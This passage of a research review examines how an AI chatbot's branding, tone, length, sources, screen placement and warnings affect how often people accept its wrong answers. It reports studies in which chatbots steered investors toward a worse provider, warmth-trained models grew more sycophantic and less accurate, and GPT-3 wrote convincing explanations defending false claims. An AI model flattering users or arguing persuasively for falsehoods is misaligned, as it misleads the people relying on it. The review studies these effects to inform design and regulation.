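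The label "doctor" also referred to a human, so the experiment tested a false claim about who wrote the answer. A chatbot that calls itself an "AI doctor" makes a different claim, and the null result for the AI nurse is more relevant to that claim.

Professionals react to these labels too. Three physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, while six who did not know found no significant difference. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* describes a similar preference among psychiatrists for decision support they believed came from people. The psychiatrists also rated summaries lower when their information was wrong (2.95 points, compared with 3.60 when it was right), so the label was not the only influence on their ratings.

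How much people rely on AI relative to experts may also be changing. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a person had written, then gave them advice from ChatGPT, other students or experts in linguistics. Measured by the weight of advice, the students relied more on ChatGPT and on the experts than on their peers. They relied more on ChatGPT than on the experts in the first comparison, but less in a later one. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI had changed in between. If so, the results of a trial of titles could go out of date quickly.

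### A bank's name and a disclosed interest

The best evidence on institutional backing comes from finance, where researchers can design a choice with one right answer for everybody in the same position. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants decided how much of 100 units of experimental money to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units per payment and 3 per cent of the final value.

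Before any growth, someone who invests 45 units keeps (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with B. Since both funds grow at the same rate, A is better however the market performs. For someone who invests all 100 units, B is better because it leaves 91.2 units, compared with 89.2 for A. The experimenters converted the final sum into pounds, so a bad choice cost participants money.

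Without advice, 64 per cent of investors chose the better provider. Others had to consult an adviser first, and a random draw decided which provider the adviser would promote. One group used a neutrally presented chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Another used the same chatbot but read that it belonged to their bank and that a participant representing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Other investors talked to human advisers who could earn a commission.

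| Adviser | Followed advice to choose the better provider (*a*) | Followed advice to choose the worse provider (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 66% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90% | 65% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 51% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 62% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The researchers expected people to be more sceptical of the bank's chatbot, but the differences between the two chatbots were small and not significant. With about 300 people in each group, the result is compatible with a bank's name lowering *r* by up to 9 points or raising it by up to 7, so a very large effect in either direction is unlikely.

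However, the experiment introduced the bank's name and the disclosure of its interest together. The name might make people trust a chatbot more while the disclosure makes them trust it less, so the two effects could cancel out. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which chatbots persuaded more people to choose sponsored products, and telling people about the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. If disclosure does little here too, then the bank's name probably did little as well. Adding a group that saw the name without the disclosure would show the name's effect on its own. The bank was also fictional, and people may have stronger feelings about a bank that has held their savings for years.

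One comparison suggests that backing can increase *a*. Among investors who had put 66 units or less into the fund, 86 per cent followed good advice from the bank's chatbot and 74 per cent followed it from the neutral one. This was an exploratory split of the data, and the researchers had predicted a difference in the opposite direction. Among investors who had put in more, 88 per cent chose the better provider when given no advice, but only 48 per cent did when either chatbot promoted the worse one. So even people who could have chosen well alone were vulnerable to bad advice, with or without the bank's name.

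The human professional's credential did not outweigh the chatbot's advantage either, though only 200 investors received professional advice. Greubel and colleagues tentatively attribute this advantage to better arguments, but their design cannot rule out an effect of the AI label itself. They also cite Merkle, who found that people were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. Reis and colleagues found the reverse for medical advice, so the value of a human credential may depend on the subject.

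### Beliefs about an AI's competence and honesty

Makers can also influence what people believe about an AI before they use it. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, an experiment by Kollerup and others varied the description of an AI dermatologist to make it seem more or less capable and honest. The description changed how much people said they trusted the system, although the information it gave stayed the same. This supports the idea that marketing can create perceived authority, but the experiment measured self-reported trust, which predicted behavior poorly in several of the earlier experiments.

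People may also need very little encouragement to follow an AI. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), 300 people rated ten statements about health from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). They then saw an AI fact-checker's verdict on each statement and could change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only a one-sentence verdict, another also saw a plausible explanation, and a third saw the verdict with a poor explanation, such as an argument about cats for a claim about humans.

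More than half of the people who saw only the verdict, with no explanation, moved their ratings towards it. The kind of explanation made some difference, but often less than receiving a verdict at all. If a single unexplained sentence has this much influence, an expert title has less room to increase *r*.

However, the figure is not an estimate of *r*. It includes right verdicts as well as wrong ones, and someone who moves from −8 to −6 has moved towards a verdict of "true" but still rejects the claim. Sergeeva and colleagues also introduced the system as an assistant for checking health misinformation, and they gave no group the same verdicts from a source with a less authoritative role. Some of the movement may therefore have come from that description rather than from the sentence itself.

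### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health combines a well-known general brand with the name of a specialist field. Landrum and colleagues report that when OpenAI announced the product, it said hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every week. The name and the announcement encourage people to ask health questions, even though OpenAI says the product is not a diagnostic tool.

The trial of the AI nurse gives some reason to expect that the word "Health" will not make people much more trusting. Participants had read that ChatGPT was not built for clinical use, yet they rated its advice as highly as the AI nurse's. Many people may already regard the ordinary chatbot as competent in medicine. But the trial did not compare ChatGPT with ChatGPT Health, and a specialist label might increase trust more for a familiar brand than for an unfamiliar "AI nurse".

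The name could also affect how many people consult the AI. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports an experiment in which Americans chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic, and 47 per cent chose the clinic. The odds of choosing it were 1.25 times as high when participants read that the patient's own doctor routinely recommended the clinic, and 1.48 times as high when they read that the doctor said studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that would raise the chance of choosing the clinic from 50 per cent to about 56 and 60 per cent respectively.

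Institutional backing can therefore increase total harm even if *r* stays the same, because more people see the errors. If a health product attracts 20 per cent more questions than a general chatbot, with the same error rate and *r*, people will act on 20 per cent more wrong answers. The product may still reduce harm if the extra questions come from people who would otherwise have asked a worse source. The formula for expected harm per answer doesn't include how much a product is used, so regulators would have to measure use as well as reliance.

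Researchers can measure one part of this with triage tests, in which they give the system written cases and check whether it correctly recommends emergency care, an appointment or treatment at home. Regulators could compare its error rate on those cases with the general chatbot's. The tests do not show how many people would follow a wrong recommendation to stay at home, or whether the name on the screen affects that number. Bean and colleagues also found that people working with a model can do much worse than the model does alone.

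The value of *r* may also differ between the two kinds of triage error, false reassurance and false alarm. In Landrum's chest-discomfort scenario, participants doubted accurate advice to treat acid reflux more than advice to seek emergency care. People might therefore resist false reassurance more than a false alarm, which would be fortunate because false reassurance can be fatal. But participants were judging advice for somebody else, and a frightened patient who hopes to avoid a hospital might be more willing to believe false reassurance.

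### A trial that could separate the causes

These experiments only partly separate the effects of official tone, credentials, brand and peer closeness. Health-Dept-Bot had an emblem, a formal tone and a reference to guidelines, any of which could have made the ASHAs pause. The AI nurse had a title and special training data but lacked ChatGPT's fame, and the bank's chatbot had a conflict of interest.

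A better trial would vary the four features independently. A chatbot that advises on medicines could have formal or plain wording, the title "clinical specialist" or no title, the name of the participant's own hospital or of an unknown company, and a story about another user or no story. All sixteen versions would contain the same sentence recommending a dose, so a wrong answer would be equally false in each. This would avoid the problem in the ASHA experiment, where the framing changed what the wrong answers claimed.

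Participants would include nurses, who know the usual doses, and parents, who mostly do not. They would choose a dose for a described child and earn a bonus if it was safe. As in the trial of chatbot names outlined earlier, they could check the medicine's leaflet, and researchers would record the same measures. Some participants would choose without advice, to show how many would make the same mistake alone.

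If people accept half of the wrong answers when a feature is absent, the trial would need about 780 people, each shown one wrong answer, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change in *r*. The trial could test all four features on the same people. It would need about 3,100 people to detect a 10-point difference between the effect of a hospital's name on parents and its effect on nurses.

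If the hospital's name raised *r* among parents and lowered it among nurses, regulators would have a reason to set a stricter limit for products aimed at the public, but not for tools that only staff use. If the user's story raised *r* most, as the ASHA results suggest it might, a limit tied to claimed expertise would not cover the most dangerous framing. If none of the four features changed *r* by more than a few points, the hospital's assistant and the plain chatbot should probably meet the same limit on wrong doses.

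## How tone, length, sources and placement on the screen change reliance

A hospital that takes its logo off its AI assistant still has to choose the assistant's tone, the length of its answers, whether it links to the medicine's leaflet and where its answers appear on the page. All chatbot makers face these choices, even those who claim no expertise. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choices matter, since students gave up correct beliefs more often after a conversation with a language model than after a one-line answer.

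Some design choices make an answer easier to check, such as a link to a dosing table or an expression of doubt that appears mainly on answers likely to be wrong. If people use such cues, *r* should fall while *a* stays the same or rises. Other choices, such as a friendly greeting or an extra paragraph, only make an answer feel complete. They can accompany a wrong dose as easily as a right one, so they don't help the parent tell the two apart and would tend to move *r* and *a* in the same direction.

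### Conversational style

People often assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement, and a chatbot that talks like a person may weaken this suspicion. Liao and Sundar tested this idea with false health claims in *Chat but Verify*. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the 477 participants thought they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got a wrong answer in either a highly or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

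People who got the more conversational answers found them more credible and showed less of the usual suspicion of machines. But all the answers were false, so the experiment does not establish how the style affects *a*. The style might make true answers more credible by the same amount. Credibility ratings also measure stated trust, which has often predicted behaviour poorly.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of them used it, and trust fell only among those who did. Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button might not have caused all of the difference.

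### Warmth and personal references

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) measured how a warm style changes the way people respond to a chatbot's right and wrong answers. The study gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question asked which animals, other than primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins. Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten with "Amazing question!" at the start, emojis throughout and a friendly offer to continue at the end.

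Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (*p* = .030). For someone who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing it, the chance would rise to about 67 per cent, with a margin of error from 52 to 80 per cent.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but warmth also raised the odds of choosing a right answer by a factor of about 1.9 (*p* = .057). The two effects are almost the same size, although the first falls just inside the usual threshold for significance and the second just outside it. Warmth probably made people slightly more willing to agree with the chatbot in general. Warmth did not significantly reduce their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because someone who rejected its answer could still pick one of two other wrong options.

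Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two people opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots checked less, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot checked more, but participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions with misleading search results, so a web search would probably help more with a child's medicine dose, which an official leaflet can settle.

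A second experiment found no effect of warmth on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the risks and recommended a budget to cover them. Participants approved or rejected the budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' assessment, and then decided again. The assistant's tone was either warm or neutral, and it either explained its points in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies or left these out.

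Between 38 and 44 per cent of all participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, depending on the version of the assistant. With every version, that was more than half of those who had approved it at first. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had rejected it at first switched to approval. Neither warmth (*p* = .61) nor personal references (*p* = .90) made a significant difference.

Warmth and personal references affected how much confidence people lost in the experts, which participants rated from 0 to 100. The plain, neutral assistant reduced that confidence the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened the effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. Tailoring and praise may have made the attempt to persuade more obvious, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

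The budget decision had no right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than over-reliance. Participants also heard a one-sided case to which the experts could not reply. Some would probably have switched whoever made that case, but no group heard it from a person for comparison. Still, the plain assistant changed as many decisions as the friendly and personalised assistants did, so removing friendliness and personalisation would not have reduced the assistant's influence.

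The flood-barrier paper cites work by Ibrahim and others in which training language models to sound warm made them less accurate and more inclined to agree with the user. If that finding holds, a warm assistant could cause more harm by making more errors, even if parents were no more likely to accept each one.

### Length

Readers may take a long explanation as a sign that its writer knows the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people, who read answers from three language models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users do not normally see.

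UC Irvine (2025) describes two gaps that the researchers looked for. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. The researchers then wrote prompts that produced explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to Koch's (2026) summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*. This is what one would expect if length only makes an answer feel complete.

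The size of the overestimate is less informative, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. People who had seen chatbots do better would reasonably have expected higher accuracy. That does not explain the effect of length. However, participants only estimated probabilities, so the experiment does not show how many more wrong answers they would have acted on.

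GPT-5's longer messages might explain part of its advantage over human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. But longer answers are not always more persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, the neutral assistant was less persuasive when it added analogies to people's jobs and hobbies. These lengthened each answer by about 21 words but added no information about the budget.

### Expressed uncertainty

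Expressions of doubt can help people only if they appear on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and adds "I'm not sure" to 30 of the 100. Suppose also that users accept 90 per cent of the answers without that phrase and 40 per cent of the answers with it.

| Where the doubt appears | *a* | *r* | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
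| On 24 right and 6 wrong answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| On 15 right and 15 wrong answers | 0.81 | 0.53 | 75 |

In the first row, the system expresses doubt at random, and users accept right and wrong answers equally often. In the second, it expresses doubt mostly about its wrong answers. Users accept the same number of answers but avoid many more of the wrong ones.

An early experiment tested the wording of such doubts. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and others had people answer medical questions with an AI search engine that sometimes expressed uncertainty. First-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people trust the system less and agree with it less often. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. *The Decision to Verify* adds that people with the AI consulted other sources less often than people without it, and got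 fewer answers right.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations in language that conveyed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so people judged the model's accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If people acted on those judgements, *r* would fall relative to *a*, but again the experiment measured only their estimates.

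That approach fails if the system's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. The players first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two systems with explanations and confidence scores. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One system answered carbon with 93 per cent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 per cent. When players and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence was little better than guessing.

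An AI's unjustified confidence can also affect people's confidence in themselves. Koch describes an experiment by Li and others in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone. A parent used to an assertive assistant might therefore feel surer of a dose even when deciding alone.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

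*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about *r* and *a*. The researchers told 308 people about "Theta", an invented AI system that used technology similar to ChatGPT's. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

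| What accompanied Theta's answer | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*r*) | *a* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.03 |

People accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The levels of *r* are therefore unusually high, so the differences between rows are more useful than the levels themselves.

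Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently (*p* = .002). When an answer had no explanation, adding sources lowered *r* by 10 points, while *a* rose by 6, though the rise was not significant on its own. When an answer had an explanation, adding sources lowered *r* by about 6 points and hardly changed *a*.

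Links make answers easier to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people accepted its answer 63 per cent of the time if they clicked on a source, 76 per cent if sources were present but they did not click, and about 81 per cent if there were no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful already, so these figures do not isolate the benefit of reading a source. The links also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Links to irrelevant or invented sources could make a wrong answer look better supported without helping anyone detect the error.

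Whether a system should give sources alone or add an explanation depends partly on how often it is right. If the same percentages applied to a system that answered 90 questions in 100 correctly, people who saw only sources would accept about 7 wrong answers and reject 24 right ones. People who also saw an explanation would accept about 8 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. Leaving out the explanation would therefore prevent one accepted error but lead people to reject six more right answers. That would not be worthwhile for film trivia, but it could be for a question about a dangerous dose.

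Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent (*p* = .002). Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. A developer that removed contradictions without correcting the answers could still make errors harder to notice. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for the user.

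Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped the trivia players give up wrong answers 12 per cent more often. But Gor and colleagues also found that players responded to features such as quotations, although coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were better signs that an answer was right. A quotation from a leaflet could therefore reassure a parent even if it had nothing to do with the child's age or weight.

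### When the explanation defends something false

A language model can produce a plausible argument for a false claim as readily as for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3 to complete the sentences "This is true because" and "This is false because" for a set of news headlines, whether or not the verdict was correct. In an experiment, 589 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without its explanation, and could then change their rating.

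A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation made both effects considerably worse, raising belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected.

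Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that lies are more convincing than the truth. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can't raise their rating of it much, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

People found explanations less credible when they did not logically support the verdict, which suggests that people paid some attention to the reasoning. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the results show the effect of good false explanations rather than average ones. GPT-3 is also an old model. Newer models probably make fewer obvious errors of logic, which would give readers fewer warning signs when an answer is wrong.

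### Placement on the screen

What people read first can shape how they judge what follows. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this with 278 people who considered buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product after each step. The researchers varied whether each was positive or negative, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

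The AI summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews.

One explanation for why a summary has more influence when people read it before the reviews is that they anchor on their first impression. Another is that people learn less from a summary after reading some reviews, but still learn details from reviews after reading a summary. Either explanation would make a summary most influential at the top of the page, where Google and Amazon put theirs. Reviews can correct a misleading summary only if people read them, and Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users were less likely to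 click on links when an AI summary appeared.

Participants often failed to notice the summary's influence. The summary swayed them more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 per cent. Helpfulness and influence are not quite the same, but the difference suggests that people who say they ignore AI summaries may still follow them.

Neither the products nor the ratings had a right answer, so the effect on *r* is again unknown. An accurate summary at the top might help people as much as a misleading one hurts them. A hospital could test whether parents catch more errors in children's doses when the official dosing table appears above the assistant's answer instead of behind a link below it.

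### Who controls these choices

A model's developer sets most of its behavior in training. Kim and colleagues suggest that models give long explanations partly because the people who rate answers during training prefer detailed ones. If so, competition for satisfied users could produce answers that people accept too readily, even if no company claims special expertise. The developer also has the most control over how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and over whether other firms can see the probabilities behind an answer.

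A firm that deploys another company's model can still change much of how its answers are presented. Yazan and colleagues made GPT-4.1 warm by instructing it to be friendly and use emojis, and Kim and colleagues used a similar instruction to limit ChatGPT's answers to 180 words. The deploying firm also decides where the answer appears, which documents the system can cite and how prominently it displays the links. A hospital could therefore make its assistant briefer and put the dosing table first, but it could not easily correct a model that sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. ChatGPT's developer controls both the model and how its answers are displayed.

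The broader form of matched presentation could cover these choices if regulators tested the whole product, because the same model might lead to a different *r* on different screens. The table provisionally ranks what they might test.

| Design choice | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational style | Probably more | Not tested | Limited: credibility ratings of false answers only |
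| Warmth | More | Probably more | Limited: wide margins, and no effect on decisions in a second experiment |
| Personal references | Unknown | Unknown | Limited: no effect on a decision with no right answer |
| Longer explanations | Probably more | Probably more | Moderate for confidence, untested for acceptance |
| Doubt matched to the model's confidence | Probably fewer | Probably the same or more | Moderate for confidence, untested for acceptance |
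| Explanations | More | More | Fairly strong: randomised, and false explanations also changed beliefs |
| Links to accurate sources | Fewer | The same or slightly more | Moderate: one large randomised experiment |
| Visible contradictions | Fewer | Not tested | Limited: three questions, not randomised |
| AI summary placed first | Unknown, but more influence | Unknown, but more influence | Moderate for shopping, untested for factual answers |

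## Whether warnings and disclaimers reduce reliance on wrong answers

The cheapest change a hospital could make to its assistant is to add a notice saying that the assistant can make mistakes. If the notice reduced parents' acceptance of wrong doses to the plain chatbot's level without affecting their acceptance of right ones, the hospital could keep its logo and regulators would have little reason to set a stricter limit. The evidence from cars is discouraging. Singer and Jenness gave every driver complete safety information, but the bolder materials still made drivers overconfident. A chatbot's notice might work better because it can appear beside the answer, when the user is deciding what to do.

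### A warning for medical students

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three cases, which were written to fit both. After each choice, the student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis, and could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

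Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9 per cent of cases with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it, so the trial found no sign that the notice worked. However, it could have missed a large effect in either direction. If the true rate without the notice is 15.3 per cent, the results are compatible with a rate of about 8 to 32 per cent with it.

The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly lower it further, which they call a "behavioural floor". If they are right, the trial provides little evidence about the people warnings are meant for, those who trust a system too much.

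The evidence for a floor is limited, though. Students chose between two diagnoses, so they could only stay or switch, whereas someone estimating a number can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice therefore nearly equals the switching rate and is only loosely comparable with 0.30. A rate of 15 per cent could also have fallen further. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, students had good reason to keep their first answer, and the trial could not measure *r* or *a*.

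Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 per cent of those who did not (*p* = .059). The notice may have made some students think harder without changing their decisions.

### General warnings in other experiments

A warning can make people more sceptical without making them check anything or change what they do. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and others in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

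Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Only about three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning, so they have little evidence for this conclusion. They also say, as Wachter and colleagues do, that an organisation's marketing can undercut its disclaimer.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports two tests of a general warning, which gave different results. Participants classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI labelled the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, all of the same kind. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without it. There were only two categories, so a mistake on one of the ten pictures the AI got wrong meant agreeing with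 it, and the error rate on those pictures is *r*.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Mistakes where the AI was wrong (*r*) | Later mistakes on such pictures, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | Such systems can reduce human error | 30% | 28% |
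| 2 | The same, plus a warning that they can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | Such systems can reduce human error | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same, plus the warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | The warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, with 198 people, the general warning clearly helped (*p* = .005). In the third, which used the same warning with new participants, the difference while the AI was on was small and not significant. In the two experiments combined, *r* was about 32 per cent without the warning and 24 per cent with it. The margin of error on this 8-point fall was almost as large as the fall itself.

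Vicente and Matute argue that the warning also stopped people from absorbing the AI's mistake. In the third experiment, once the AI was off, people who had used it without a warning did significantly worse than people who had never used it, while those who had used it with a warning did not. But the groups with and without the warning did not differ significantly from each other, and that comparison is the direct test of the warning's effect.

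In these two experiments, even participants who saw no warning read one favourable sentence about AI. The warning therefore had to counteract a mild promotional claim, and it did so in one of the two experiments. A hospital's logo may be harder to counteract than a single sentence.

The warning did not noticeably increase mistakes on pictures that the AI labelled correctly. In the second experiment, both groups made mistakes on about 6 per cent of the hardest of these. But most people could see the right answer for themselves, so even someone who ignored the AI would usually have agreed with it. A parent who doesn't know the right dose could lose more by doubting a correct answer.

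Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which people needed more help. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was equally likely to be right or wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer after the advice reminding them to verify it because the model might not know their circumstances. Others saw advice with the model's least certain words highlighted in red and pink, or advice that argued for an option without naming it. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

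| Form of the advice | Right advice adopted (*a*) | Wrong advice adopted (*r*) | *a* − *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.14 |
| Answer not named | 58% | 37% | 0.21 |

The disclaimer was the only one of the three changes that significantly improved the ratio of *a* to *r* (*p* = .04). It does not seem to have reduced reliance on right answers, since *a* was slightly, though not significantly, higher with it. This is the best result for a general disclaimer in these experiments, but each figure for *r* is based on at most about 100 decisions, all about the same two questions. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of questions that people ultimately answered correctly.

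The disclaimer worked less well on a second task, in which the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. If moving an estimate more than halfway to the advice counts as adopting it, the disclaimer lowered the adoption of bad advice from 61 to 53 per cent and of good advice from 80 to 74 per cent, but neither change was significant. The disclaimer seems to have made people a little more cautious about all advice on this task, without helping them tell good from bad.

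### Stating how often the system is wrong

A notice can also state the AI's accuracy. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, 175 students read that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 per cent were correct, or neither. Although the two statements are equivalent, *r* was 13 per cent in the group that read about errors and 20 per cent in the group that read about correct recommendations.

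There is better evidence for telling people how often an AI is right or wrong than for wording that figure as an error rate. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise the error rate, but in their study the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The group that read about errors did significantly better only than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. They also cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, with no difference between the two.

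The figure may reduce reliance because reading about errors beforehand prompts people to look at each picture more carefully, not because it corrects their beliefs about how often the AI is wrong. Students who received no figure followed the AI's wrong labels most often, yet they afterwards estimated that it was wrong 22 per cent of the time, which was close to the true 17 per cent and more accurate than either other group's estimate.

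*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* is a larger test of the same idea, with advisers of different quality. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and asked them to pick the honest one. After choosing for five transcripts, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI had got one, two or three of the five right, and some participants learned how many.

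| AI's accuracy | Took the AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Took the AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | Final score, accuracy hidden | Final score, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

When people did not know how accurate the advisers were, they used all three about equally. Disclosing the accuracy significantly reduced use of the two poor advisers and hardly affected use of the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that participants expected the AI to get about three in five right on average, so the disclosure surprised only those with a worse adviser.

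The worst adviser lowered people's scores by 5 points compared with their first guesses, but only without disclosure. The two groups still finished with almost the same score, because the group without disclosure happened to start about 6 points ahead. The evidence that disclosure improved decisions is stronger for the middling adviser, because the informed group's final score was significantly higher.

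The switching rates combine right and wrong guesses, so they do not show how many right guesses people gave up. Rejecting nearly everything is sensible when an adviser is wrong four times out of five. But if a hospital's assistant gets 98 per cent of doses right and parents expect 90, telling them the true figure might persuade them to check less and so accept more of the wrong doses. An overall accuracy figure helps people choose between advisers, but it does not help a parent tell which of a good adviser's answers are wrong.

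### Directing attention to the likely errors

Telling people where a system fails could help them rely less on its wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite Cabrera and others, who gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. These descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three tasks. The hospital might similarly warn that the assistant often makes mistakes about doses for premature babies, but it would first have to test the assistant on such questions.

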